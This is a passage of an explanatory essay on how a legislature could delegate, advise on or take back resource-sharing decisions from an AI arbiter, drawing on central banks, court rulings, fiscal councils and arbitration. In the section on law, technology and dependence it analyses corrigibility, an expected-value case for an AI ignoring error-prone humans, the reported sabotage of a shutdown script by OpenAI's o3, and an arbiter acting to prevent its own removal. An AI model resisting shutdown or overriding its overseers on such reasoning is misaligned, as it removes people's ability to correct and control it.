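British ministers can change the Bank of England's inflation target by letter, but they can't dismiss a committee member for voting against their wishes. Canadian legislatures can set aside many rulings on rights by a simple majority. Quebec used this power before any court had ruled on its 2019 law banning some public employees from wearing religious symbols, and renewed the override in 2024. The European Central Bank's power is the hardest to take back, because any one member state can block a change to its mandate. Governments can also weaken a body without using any of these rules,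 as Hungary did when it stopped funding its fiscal council's staff.

### How hard withdrawal should be

Delegation doesn't solve the commitment problem if the government can take the power back too easily. In the earlier inflation example, a government gained 8 by breaking a promise that people believed. Suppose it hands control of interest rates to a central bank, and would lose 5 in reputation and parliamentary time by taking it back. It will take control back, because 8 is more than 5. People foresee this and expect 4% inflation, so the country ends up with the old loss of 8 plus the loss from taking back control. If the government would lose 10 instead, it leaves the bank alone and people can believe the promise.

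But a cost of 1,000 would be too high, because the government would then leave a disastrous mistake uncorrected even if it did 900 units of harm. The best cost is higher than the everyday temptation and lower than the harm from a serious failure.

Susanne Lohmann reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, it should be difficult but possible for the government to override the central bank. The bank then sets policy alone in normal times and gives way to the government in extreme ones, so the government never has to use the override. That might explain why Australia's government has never used its own. But the bank may be giving way in private, so an unused override is poor evidence of independence.

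With digital minds, the temptation could grow. In the earlier illustration, humans kept 160 units of income under their promise and could have had 200 by breaking it, so a barrier worth 50 would have protected the bargain. If the digital minds' share rose from 40 units to 400, the same barrier would be far too low. A procedure that looks demanding when a legislature creates an arbiter may therefore be too weak later, when there is more to take.

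### Two American rulings

In the United States, Congress creates an agency and the president appoints its leaders, so each can claim to be its principal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on two cases in which a president had tried to dismiss officials Congress meant to protect.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that President Trump could dismiss two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed a president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these when he dismissed the two in March 2025. He did so because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to a single president, who answers to the voters, and that presidents can't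 answer for subordinates they can't dismiss. He thought the FTC clearly used executive power because it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them. The Court abandoned a unanimous 1935 decision that had protected the same commission.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision to build a workable government. She cited that decision's reasoning that officials who can be fired at will can't be expected to stay independent of the person who can fire them.

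Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but warned of a "ratchet effect". Congress gave these agencies broad powers by simple majority, apparently assuming that presidents would not control them. Now that presidents do, they have a strong reason to veto any law that takes the powers back, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. An AI arbiter could become permanent in the same way if those who gained from its rulings could block a vote to remove it.

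In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Roberts began with the Revolutionary War, when Congress printed so much money that it had to "tie its own hands" by giving a bank the power to create money. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control, and the majority placed the Federal Reserve in that tradition. A president therefore needs a substantial reason to dismiss a governor. Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the job, and whether the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement.

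The majority kept Lisa Cook in office because she had received no proper notice and no chance to respond to the accusation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Federal Reserve, which she denies. The government argued unsuccessfully that Trump's social media post, "Cook must resign, now!!!", was sufficient. The majority did not decide whether the alleged fraud would be reason enough to remove her.

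Four justices dissented, for different reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that Justice Thomas thought the law required very little cause for removal, and would have struck down the protection if he had to rule on it. Justice Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to deciding novel questions on an undeveloped record. Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension" with the FTC ruling. Her concern has merit, because the Federal Reserve also writes and enforces rules for banks, and the majority's exception depends more on history than on what the institution does.

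An AI arbiter has no eighteenth-century precedent. If it used executive power, Congress probably could not protect the officials in charge of it from dismissal by the president. An arbiter that only judged disputes might be different, since the FTC ruling left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.

The *Cook* ruling left Trump free to try again to fire Cook. On 7 October he set up a three-member committee to investigate her, and her lawyers at first welcomed the chance to clear her name, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. They later complained that one member, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had prejudged the case. They also objected that Cook would have to hand over documents at once but would see the White House's only a week before the hearing, CBS News'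 *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports. The closed hearing is now due on 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Her lawyers have said she will not attend, and the committee has reserved the right to hold her absence against her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

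Cook says the real issue is her votes on interest rates, which Trump wants much lower. If he could replace her, his appointees would hold a majority on the Federal Reserve's board, as AP noted in June. Replacing members can thus let a president overrule decisions that he has no power to overrule directly. Even the threat of removal may be enough, because a governor who could lose her job over any past misstep would surely think about that when she voted. There is little sign of this so far. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September, and The Straits Times reports that Cook has always voted with the majority. But Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia, told AP that the Federal Reserve's independence is less robust now that no other body in Washington shares it.

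### Mexico replaces its judges

Mexico went much further in September 2024, when the governing party and its allies amended the constitution so that voters would choose every federal judge. The Supreme Court considered striking down part of the reform, but only seven of its eleven members were in favour and it needed eight. On 1 June 2025 voters filled about half of the federal posts, including all nine seats on the smaller Supreme Court. The reform scheduled elections for the rest in 2027.

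About 13% of the electorate voted. Leaflets telling people whom to vote for had circulated beforehand, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats appeared on some of them. In theory the reform made the judges answerable to the whole country, but with turnout so low, they may owe their posts to whoever organised those who did vote.

In November 2025, in its most prominent early decision about money, the new court rejected appeals by companies belonging to the billionaire Ricardo Salinas Pliego. The companies had spent years contesting tax bills totaling nearly 50 billion pesos. Supporters of the reform could present this as a court finally standing up to the rich, and critics as a court siding with a government that was publicly feuding with him. The case doesn't settle who is right, because an impartial court might have ruled the same way.

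A two-thirds rule protected Mexico's old judges, as one still protects Germany's, until a single coalition could muster two-thirds of the votes. An arbiter meant to protect digital minds could lose its protection in the same way. If only humans could vote, and most of them turned against the bargain, a supermajority rule would merely delay them.

### Law, technology and dependence

A legislature could quickly end an AI arbiter's legal authority by repealing the law that authorizes it. But somebody would still need the technical ability to switch the system off, retrain it or replace it, and society would have to manage without it. The First Bank of the United States closed when its charter lapsed in 1811, but an AI might keep running on a company's servers or in another country, and people might keep following its rulings because they had no alternative.

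Rost therefore argues that shutdown must be guaranteed technically as well as by law. Identifiable human institutions should hold the authority to override the AI, and they must be able to use that authority with the abilities they have. A legislature that needed the AI's help to find all the AI's copies would not meet this requirement.

The AI would also have to let people correct it. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when people try to shut it down or change its goals, even though it has incentives to resist. Those incentives arise with almost any goal, because an AI can't achieve its goal while it is off. Designers could reward the AI equally for finishing its task and for shutting down, but it would then have no reason to keep the off switch working.

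*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, suggested that an AI might accept correction if it was unsure what people wanted. For example, an AI arbiter might estimate that a ruling has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead would then have an expected net benefit of 7 − 3 = 4. If people can block the ruling, and can always tell whether it is harmful, the expected benefit rises to 7, so the arbiter has a reason to leave the decision to them.

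But if people misjudge rulings 40% of the time, they will block many good ones and allow some bad ones, and the expected benefit of deferring to them falls to 3. The arbiter would then estimate that ignoring them does more good. In this example, that happens when people are wrong more than 30% of the time. The arbiter therefore has less incentive to accept correction as the capability gap grows.

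Less capable systems have already failed simple tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety organisation, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 out of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Models from Anthropic and Google complied. Training that rewards finishing tasks may explain o3's behaviour better than any wish to survive, but a legislature would have the same trouble removing such a system either way. Rost considers it an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible once it is capable enough to resist, though he adds that research is moving fast.

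Even a perfectly obedient AI could be hard to give up. If it settled a million disputes a year, the people who once did that work would retire or forget how to do it. Asking them to review the AI's rulings wouldn't fully preserve their skill, because criticising someone else's answer takes less practice than finding one. Their reviews might sound competent long after they could no longer decide a hard case alone, and people would be less likely to notice this the better the AI performed.

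The United States has taken power back from a useful delegate, its central bank. After the First Bank of the United States closed, the financial turmoil that followed the War of 1812 persuaded Congress to charter a second one. President Jackson vetoed an extension of that bank's charter in 1832, and the country had no central bank for about eighty years. The Supreme Court partly blames his campaign for the financial panics of 1837, 1857, 1873, 1893 and 1907. That explanation may be too simple, since Canada had no central bank until 1935 and suffered fewer panics. Still, Americans could manage without a central bank, though with some harm, because commercial banks kept lending. A society that had let an AI run its electricity supply might have no similar fallback.

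### An arbiter with interests of its own

Taking back the power becomes morally harder if the arbiter is a digital mind. A judge who loses her post goes on living, but deleting an AI with interests might be closer to killing it, and retraining it could turn it into someone else. Officials who believed this might hesitate to remove the arbiter even when they had strong evidence that it was ruling badly. The arbiter would also have a personal stake in its rulings, because the digital minds' share of energy would include its own.

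A legislature could avoid some of this by removing the arbiter from power without deleting it. It could promise to preserve the arbiter and let it run again later as an ordinary digital mind with no authority. The arbiter would then lose less by stepping down, though it might still resist if it thought its successor would be unjust. Developers could instead build an arbiter that was content to be deleted, but as with consent, its contentment would not prove that deletion did it no wrong, because they had designed it to feel that way. The simplest solution would be to choose a system without interests, if anyone could tell which systems have none.

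Cook has kept her office while the courts consider her removal, which protects her from being removed on a pretext. The same rule could be dangerous with an AI arbiter that thinks far faster than people, because a week's notice might give it enough time to prevent its own removal. It would be safer to suspend the arbiter first and hear its defence afterwards. But a government could then suspend it on a pretext just before an important ruling. The government would have less to gain if the arbiter's cases went to a substitute that both groups had approved in advance.

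### Should humans be able to reverse a handoff?

In the Forethought interview, Adelstein and his host discussed whether humans should be able to take control back after handing it to AI, or should "tie ourselves to the mast". The case for making the handoff permanent is the commitment problem on a very large scale. If humans could reverse the handoff whenever they liked, digital minds would always face the risk that a future majority would seize everything they had. A human right to take back control might also lock in present human values, which Adelstein fears.

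However, a society can make a reversible handoff permanent later, but it can't reverse a permanent one. This matters a great deal if nobody can yet tell whether an AI is good at moral philosophy. A permanent handoff would also lock in the AI's values if its apparent willingness to revise them turned out to be false. Rost finds that the theory most favourable to limited AI authority compares government to a trustee. A trustee may have authority over people who never chose it, provided it acts in their interest and they can end the arrangement.

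The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Digital minds need assurance about their share, which depends on the mandate, whereas humans need to be able to remove a faulty system. A legislature could therefore make the arbiter easy to replace but the shares hard to change, so that any replacement would have to apply the same shares.

That arrangement would work only if replacing the arbiter didn't indirectly change the shares. In Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation of the Federal Reserve, new members seemed to move interest rates more than a new mandate did. So the people who dismiss an arbiter should not choose its successor. They could instead draw one at random from several systems that had already passed the same tests, provided the systems differed enough not to share the dismissed arbiter's fault.

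### Expiry dates, renewal votes and human alternatives

An expiry date ends a body's authority unless legislators act to extend it. The First and Second Banks had twenty-year charters. So did the Federal Reserve's regional banks, until Congress removed the time limit in 1927.

An expiry date reverses the ratchet that Gorsuch described, because the power lapses unless legislators renew it. Jackson would have needed a new law from Congress to close the Second Bank early, but because its charter was due to run out, he only had to veto the renewal. The drawback is that promises become less credible as the expiry date approaches. If an arbiter's authority lasts five years, a digital mind in the fourth year has little reason to start work whose rewards will come in the seventh. Legislators could reduce this problem by voting on an extension two years early, or by letting the arbiter's powers expire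 while its past awards stay in force. Some investment treaties similarly protect existing investors for ten or twenty years after a state withdraws.

More frequent renewal votes give legislators regular chances to object, but the votes can become a formality. Britain's law on military discipline lapses unless both houses of Parliament agree each year to continue it, a practice that began with seventeenth-century fears of a standing army. No modern Parliament has let the law lapse, because the armed forces couldn't function without it. Legislators would be just as unlikely to vote against an AI they couldn't do without.

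Both expiry and renewal therefore depend on having an alternative ready. A legislature could maintain one by sending a random 2% of an arbiter's cases to people, who would decide them from scratch without seeing the AI's answer. With a million cases a year, that would be 20,000 cases, which would require 100 adjudicators if each could decide 200. Their rulings could also be compared with the AI's.

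Those 100 people could not take over the other 980,000 cases. In an emergency the legislature would need a simple rule for most of them, such as leaving everyone's share unchanged, so that the adjudicators could focus on cases where delay might kill a person or a digital mind. A second AI from a different developer could take on more of the work, but it might have the same faults and would leave people just as dependent on AI. The legislature could test its preparations by switching the arbiter off for a week every year. If ministers refused to do this because it was too dangerous, legislators would know that they could no longer abolish the arbiter in practice.

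## Is advice enough? Fiscal councils and grants commissions

A legislature could avoid many of these difficulties by using an AI only as an adviser. The AI would recommend a division of resources between humans and digital minds, or predict the effects of several, and elected politicians would choose. That would respect Tucker's bar on unelected bodies making distributive choices, and Estlund and Waldron don't object to experts who only advise. Fiscal councils and grants commissions already work like this, and their history gives some idea of how much choice the politicians keep.

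### How a fiscal council influences a budget

Governments tend to borrow too much, partly because future taxpayers can't vote and partly because an optimistic forecast makes a budget look affordable. Suppose a government expects £1,000 billion in revenue and plans to spend £990 billion. If a realistic revenue forecast is £980 billion, the planned £10 billion surplus is a £10 billion deficit. An independent forecaster can point this out before the government spends the money.

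Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) goes further, because the government adopts its forecasts as the official ones. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), only its Belgian and Dutch equivalents also produce the official forecasts. Many other councils publish a rival forecast. The OBR also checks the government's costings, its estimates of what each tax or spending measure will cost once people change their behaviour in response. The Treasury writes the fiscal rules. Since a recent change in the law, the OBR has given its verdict on them once a year instead of twice.

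Some governments must also "comply or explain", meaning that they either follow the council's assessment or reject it and say publicly why. Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* explains that an EU directive has included this principle since April 2024.

The OBR may not examine alternative policies or comment on the merits of the government's own, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). An AI that compared several ways of dividing energy would therefore be doing something the OBR is not allowed to do. The Dutch bureau is a closer precedent because it estimates the effects of the parties' election programmes so that voters can compare them.

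### Do councils improve budgets?

Official forecasts tend to be optimistic. Jeffrey Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated the budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

Councils seem to help. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, reported tentative evidence from the IMF's 2016 data that countries with a council made more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied more often with their fiscal rules. Wolf Heinrich Reuter (2019), in *When and Why Do Countries Break Their National Fiscal Rules?*, studied 51 rules in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments complied about half the time, and more often when an independent body monitored or enforced the rule. Independent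 fiscal institutions may also reduce the cost of government borrowing, according to evidence cited by Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) in *The OBR*.

It is hard to know how much of this the councils caused. A country whose voters dislike debt may both create a council and borrow less. EU countries had less choice after the debt crisis, because new European rules required most of them to set up independent monitoring. But many of those councils started work as economies were recovering, when forecasts were less likely to be too optimistic anyway.

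Councils also vary a great deal. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 54 at the end of 2024, and in an earlier edition from the IMF, staff numbers ranged from three to more than 200. The link with better budgets is clearest for councils that are independent in practice and prominent in public debate. But a government that tolerates such a council might have budgeted carefully without it.

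Independence doesn't prevent honest mistakes either. The OBR overestimated growth and underestimated inflation in the years up to 2023–24, after the pandemic and the energy crisis, and so predicted far too little borrowing.

### Hungary and Britain

In *What Should Fiscal Councils Do?*, Lars Calmfors and Simon Wren-Lewis (2011) thought politicians were unlikely to hand tax and spending decisions to experts, so they saw advisory councils as the realistic option. They also worried about how such councils would survive, since the government a council criticises usually funds it.

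Hungary had just provided an example. Its fiscal council began work in 2009 under George Kopits, a former IMF economist, with its own team of analysts. In 2010 it criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government. The government responded by cutting nearly all the council's funding, and the analysts lost their jobs. It then replaced the council's members with the head of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by Hungary's president. A new constitution later gave this council a veto over budgets while public debt is high. The new council had far more formal power than Kopits's, but it never used the veto to stop an Orbán budget. A veto does little unless a council also has independent members and the staff to check the figures.

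Britain's government avoided advice in 2022 by turning down the OBR's offer of a forecast. On 23 September the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year in a "mini-budget" without one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, government borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England bought bonds to stop a crisis among pension funds. Within a month Kwarteng had lost his job and the prime minister, Liz Truss, had announced her resignation. The missing forecast was only part of the problem. Gabor Pinter (2023), in the Bank of England paper *An Anatomy of the 2022 Gilt Market Crisis*, estimated that forced selling by pension funds and similar investors caused at least half of the fall in bond prices.

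Under the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a report before a minister announces a major measure to the House of Commons. If it doesn't ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee (the MPs who oversee the Treasury) and assess the cost anyway. A measure is major if it costs at least 1% of GDP in any year, according to Full Fact's *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out*. Kwarteng's tax cuts would easily have passed that threshold. The law exempts temporary responses to an emergency, which would probably have covered the help with energy bills he confirmed the same day but not the permanent tax cuts. The law doesn't stop a government from going ahead even if the OBR's report is highly critical.

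Investors punished Truss's government by demanding higher interest on its debt. Digital minds without votes or savings would have no similar way to punish a legislature that rejected an AI's advice about their share. Advice alone therefore wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because the majority could ignore it and take everything.

The OBR's worst failure was in managing its website, not in economics. On 26 November 2025, people got hold of its forecast, which contained details of the Budget, about 40 minutes before the Chancellor's speech because the OBR had set up the site wrongly. An investigation found "heavy damage" to the OBR's reputation, according to PoliticsHome's *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation*. City AM's *OBR chair Richard Hughes resigns after leak ‘inflicted heavy damage’ on watchdog* reported that somebody had also opened the March forecast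 early. Hughes took responsibility and resigned on 1 December.

The error made the OBR more dependent on the government. The OBR moved its main forecasts to the government's website, and the Treasury published the March 2026 forecast on its behalf. The Treasury also took more than six months to nominate a new chair, Jonathan Haskel, whom MPs approved in July. The two remaining leaders say nobody in government pressed them to change their analysis that year. But a government that wanted a weaker council could have taken advantage of the situation. Simon Hoare, who chairs another Commons committee, suggested considering whether the Treasury should take back the OBR's work, according to Civil Service World's *OBR chair Richard Hughes quits over Budget-document bungle*.

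### When a forecast settles the decision

Other critics think the OBR has too much influence. Suppose the government in the earlier example, which spends £990 billion, has a fiscal rule that forbids a deficit. If the council expects £1,000 billion in revenue, the government has £10 billion to spare. If the council then lowers its forecast by 1%, the government has nothing to spare, and if it lowers the forecast any further, the government has to cut spending, raise taxes or break its rule. The council hasn't recommended any of these, but its forecast determines how much money the government has to find.

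Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, blames Chancellors for leaving themselves "razor-thin margins", according to WiredGov's *Don't shoot the messenger*. With £50 billion to spare, the government could have ignored the forecast revision. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, replies that revisions to a five-year forecast are bound to be partly random, and that governments tend to respond by changing investment because running costs are harder to cut. Work on roads and hospitals then stops and starts for no good reason. Hillier is right about who chose the margins, but Davies's point would still matter for the design of an AI adviser. If a law cut the digital minds' energy whenever an AI predicted a shortage for humans, the prediction would work as a ruling even if the law called it advice.

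An adviser also needs something definite to assess. In November 2026 the OBR told MPs that much of the latest Budget was not detailed enough to assess accurately (Brusnahan 2026, *OBR*). A legislature could give an AI adviser the same problem by promising digital minds a "fair transition" with no dates or amounts.

### Sharing money among states

Grants commissions advise openly on who gets what. Australia's Commonwealth Grants Commission advises the federal treasurer on how to share the revenue from a national sales tax among the states. It estimates what each state would have to spend to provide services of average quality and what the state could raise at average tax rates, and the grant covers the difference.

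A simplified version with two states of one million people each, and $6 billion to share, looks like this:

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of average services | $10bn | $11bn |
| Revenue at average tax rates | $9bn | $6bn |
| Grant | $1bn | $5bn |

An equal split would give each state $3 billion. Southland receives more because it has fewer mines to tax and more remote towns to serve. It can't halve its own taxes and have the grant make up the lost revenue, because the calculation uses average tax rates.

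Now suppose Northland's mines bring in another $500 million. The two states' gaps shrink to $5.5 billion in total, which leaves $500 million to share equally. Northland's grant falls to $750 million and Southland's rises to $5.25 billion, so Northland keeps only half of its windfall. In general, a state keeps a fraction of its windfall equal to its share of the population. Western Australia had about a tenth of Australia's people, so it lost around nine-tenths of the extra revenue from its mining boom. By 2015–16 it was receiving about 30% of what an equal split per person would have given it.

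Western Australians were furious, and in 2018 the federal government passed a law changing the formula, with the support of both main parties. The law compares states with the stronger of New South Wales and Victoria instead of with the richest state. It also guarantees every state at least 70% of an equal share per person, rising later to 75%. In the example, a 75% minimum would raise Northland's grant from $1 billion to $2.25 billion and leave Southland $1.25 billion short of what it needs for average services. The federal government promised extra money to keep the other states from losing out, and this has cost far more than expected because iron ore prices stayed high.

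The commission itself had developed the old standard of fairness in the 1930s, and governments accepted it for decades. An advisory body can therefore shape a country's idea of a fair division without any power to impose it. But politicians could replace that idea, and they did so in public, by a vote. The new formula may not be fairer, since it mainly helped a rich state with enough parliamentary seats to influence a federal election.

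India's Finance Commission, which the president appoints at least every five years, recommends how much central tax revenue should go to the states and how to divide it among them. For 2021–26 it recommended giving the states 41% of the shared pool. It based 45% of the division on how far a state's income per person fell below that of a rich state, and 15% each on population and area. Most of the rest depended on forests and success in lowering birth rates.

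The reward for low fertility addressed a problem that would be much worse with digital minds. If funds are divided by population, a state that slows its population growth gets a smaller share. Indian commissions therefore relied for decades on the 1971 census, and when the commission for 2021–26 switched to the 2011 figures, it added the reward to compensate. Freezing the count of digital minds at an early date would remove the incentive to make copies for extra shares, but each new mind would then get less.

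The Indian government must tell parliament what it has done about the commission's recommendations, and it usually accepts the tax shares. But in 2020 it declined to pay special grants, worth about 68 billion rupees, that the commission had recommended for three states. It can also raise money through surcharges, which it doesn't have to share. These grew from about 10% of central tax revenue to about 20% in the decade to 2020–21. If a fifth of revenue lies outside the pool, 41% of the pool is only about 33% of total revenue. A legislature could likewise accept an AI's advice to give digital minds 30% of "public" computing power while moving most computers into another category.

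### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Ministers were able to reject some of this advice because they could understand it and had other people to ask. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has described two ways people could lose that ability. In a *trust handoff*, people put an AI in a position where it could do them serious harm if it chose to. In a *decision handoff*, they let it decide, either formally or because the humans who are supposed to decide approve whatever it suggests.

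Either can happen without the other. A programmer who uses AI to write code that she can't fully check has trusted it not to plant a security flaw, even if she makes all the design choices. A board might hire a chief executive who would never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still regret letting her set the company's direction because her values differ from the board's. An AI adviser could be perfectly honest and still have an idea of fairness that most people reject.

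In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI systems negotiate a treaty and a human committee approves it. The committee has the legal power to refuse, but whenever it objected in the past, the AI systems patiently explained why it was wrong until it agreed. Its members now think objecting is a waste of time.

This can happen even to a diligent and capable committee. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which five are bad. A careful legislator objects to 20, including three of the bad ones. If she blocks all 20, she prevents three mistakes but also blocks 17 good recommendations. If each kind of mistake does equal harm, she would do better to approve everything, and after a few years she may notice this and stop objecting. If a later version of the AI makes 30 bad recommendations, she'll probably approve those too.

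Critics find Kokotajlo's terms imprecise because trust and oversight come in degrees, and people may never knowingly hand over control at any particular moment. Shareholders rely on employees who could ruin the company if they all conspired, yet nobody would say the shareholders had given up control. One critic would rather ask how strong the checks are and how much power a single AI has. Those questions are probably more useful for designing an institution, but Kokotajlo's distinction still helps show why it is a mistake to look only at who signs the decision, as the word "advisory" encourages people to do.

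### How people use advice from AI

Experiments confirm that people can defer too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but even in their own field their accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

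Explaining an AI's advice may not stop people from accepting it when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that forcing people to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. However, people liked these methods least.

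People can also ignore good advice. Kentucky required judges to consider a computer's risk score when deciding whom to release before trial. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that this had only a small effect on release rates, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Legislators might do the same, especially if voters blamed them for the result. Their task would also be harder than the radiologists', because a biopsy can eventually settle whether a scan showed cancer, but no comparable test can settle whether a share is fair.

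### The United Arab Emirates' AI adviser

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, as The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported. Unlike Albania, the UAE did not call the system a minister.

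On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a fuller version called the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, its 32 specialised AI advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. The system also tracks whether officials carry out decisions. tbreak (2026), citing other news reports, adds that the system links each subject to past cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation.

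Formally, the system only advises, since the announcement doesn't give it a vote. But at the same meeting the cabinet approved a separate system for issuing its decisions, "supported by agentic AI technologies", meaning AI that can carry out tasks by itself. The official description is too vague to show whether this AI would draft and circulate decisions that ministers have already made or do something closer to making them.

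Several features could turn the advice into decisions. The system draws on an "approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves the sources can influence the recommendations. The government wants faster decisions, which leaves ministers less time to disagree, and it keeps cabinet matters confidential, so outsiders may have no chance to find mistakes. According to the Dubai Media Office, the prime minister has told every government team to join a wider project to bring agentic AI into public services, so a minister who often rejected the system's advice might worry about looking unenthusiastic. The system hasn't been running long enough to judge whether ministers defer to it too much. Voters don't choose the UAE's government, so the case can't show whether an elected cabinet would behave the same way.

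### Testing whether advice is still advice

A legislature that wanted an AI's advice on shares could ask its members to record their preferred division and their reasons before seeing the AI's. The AI could then describe the effects of several divisions without recommending one. Digital minds could appoint a second adviser, so that legislators heard objections they would never have thought of. That would help only if people could understand how the two advisers disagreed.

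The legislature could also measure how much its members deferred to the AI. With the members' consent, auditors could put a serious mistake, such as a double-counted population, into one recommendation in 50 and reveal it before the legislature voted. A low detection rate would mean that members were approving figures they hadn't checked properly. To find out whether members also deferred on values, auditors could give two randomly chosen groups the same facts but different recommendations, again revealing the test before any vote. If the AI recommended giving digital minds 20% to one group and 40% to the other, and each group chose about the share recommended to it, the AI would in effect be setting the share.

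## Must both sides consent? International arbitration

Parties that agree to arbitration promise to accept the result even if they lose, whereas a legislature can ignore its advisers. The arbitrators' authority comes from that promise, not from being elected or claiming to represent voters. Arbitration is therefore the closest human model for a dispute between two communities that have no common government, or can't agree on who should vote for one.

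### How an arbitration works

Abyei is a disputed district between northern and southern Sudan. The Ngok Dinka live there all year and mostly sided with the south in Sudan's civil war. The Misseriya, Arab herders, bring their cattle there in the dry season. A 2005 peace agreement promised Abyei's residents a vote on whether to join the south. A commission of experts drew the district's boundaries, but the government in Khartoum rejected them.

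1. Both sides agree to arbitrate. In July 2008, after fighting had destroyed Abyei town, the government signed an agreement with the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army (SPLM/A), the south's main armed movement.
2. They define the question. The tribunal had to decide whether the experts had exceeded their mandate, which was to find the area of nine Ngok Dinka chiefdoms as it stood in 1905. Only if they had could the tribunal draw its own lines.
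3. Each side chooses arbitrators, in this case two each.
4. The arbitrators choose a neutral chair. These four couldn't agree, so the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that administers such cases, appointed one.
5. The tribunal hears both sides and makes an award, with reasons. It did so in July 2009, about a year after the agreement.
6. The loser may be able to challenge the award, but only on narrow grounds. The Abyei agreement allowed no appeal. The convention that governs many investment cases allows annulment for five reasons: a badly constituted tribunal, a clear excess of power, corruption, a serious breach of basic procedure, or a failure to give reasons.
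7. The winner enforces the award. A company that wins money can ask courts in more than 170 countries to seize the loser's assets, under the New York Convention of 1958. No court could seize a district of Sudan, so the Abyei award depended on the two sides keeping their word.

The question in the second step usually leaves arbitrators much less freedom than the word "arbiter" suggests. The Abyei tribunal could not consider what division would be fair to herders and farmers. Parties may authorise a tribunal to decide by fairness alone, but they rarely do. Bolivia and Paraguay gave arbitrators this power in 1938 over their Gran Chaco border, though their diplomats had already secretly agreed on the line. An AI that chose a fair share for digital minds would therefore have a power that states have almost never given a tribunal in earnest.

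Letting each side choose arbitrators can also introduce bias. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev gave 257 arbitration professionals an imaginary case, varied which side had appointed them, and found that they tended to favour that side. If humans and digital minds each named an AI, each system might favour the side that named it, and the neutral chair would in effect decide.

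### Land, water and compliance

The Abyei tribunal found that the experts had partly exceeded their mandate. It reduced the district from about 18,500 square kilometres to about 10,500 and left the Heglig oil field outside it, but confirmed that the Misseriya could still graze their cattle inside. Both sides accepted the award immediately. The promised vote, due in January 2011, never took place because the two sides couldn't agree on whether the Misseriya counted as residents, a question nobody had asked the arbitrators to decide. Sudan's army seized Abyei town that May, and the district's status remains in dispute. An award that gave digital minds 30% of the energy could fail in the same way if nobody had settled who counted as a digital mind.

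Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000 that killed tens of thousands of people. They then asked a five-member commission to set the border under colonial treaties, and barred it from deciding on the basis of fairness. In April 2002 the commission put Badme, the village where the war began, in Eritrea. Ethiopia welcomed the decision at first, then called it unjust and kept its troops in Badme. The commission couldn't get access to put up boundary posts, so it listed the border's coordinates and dissolved. Ethiopia, by far the larger country, did not fully accept the decision until 2018, when a new prime minister wanted peace. In 2009 a separate commission ordered Ethiopia to pay about $164 million in war damages and Eritrea about $174 million, but neither seems to have paid.

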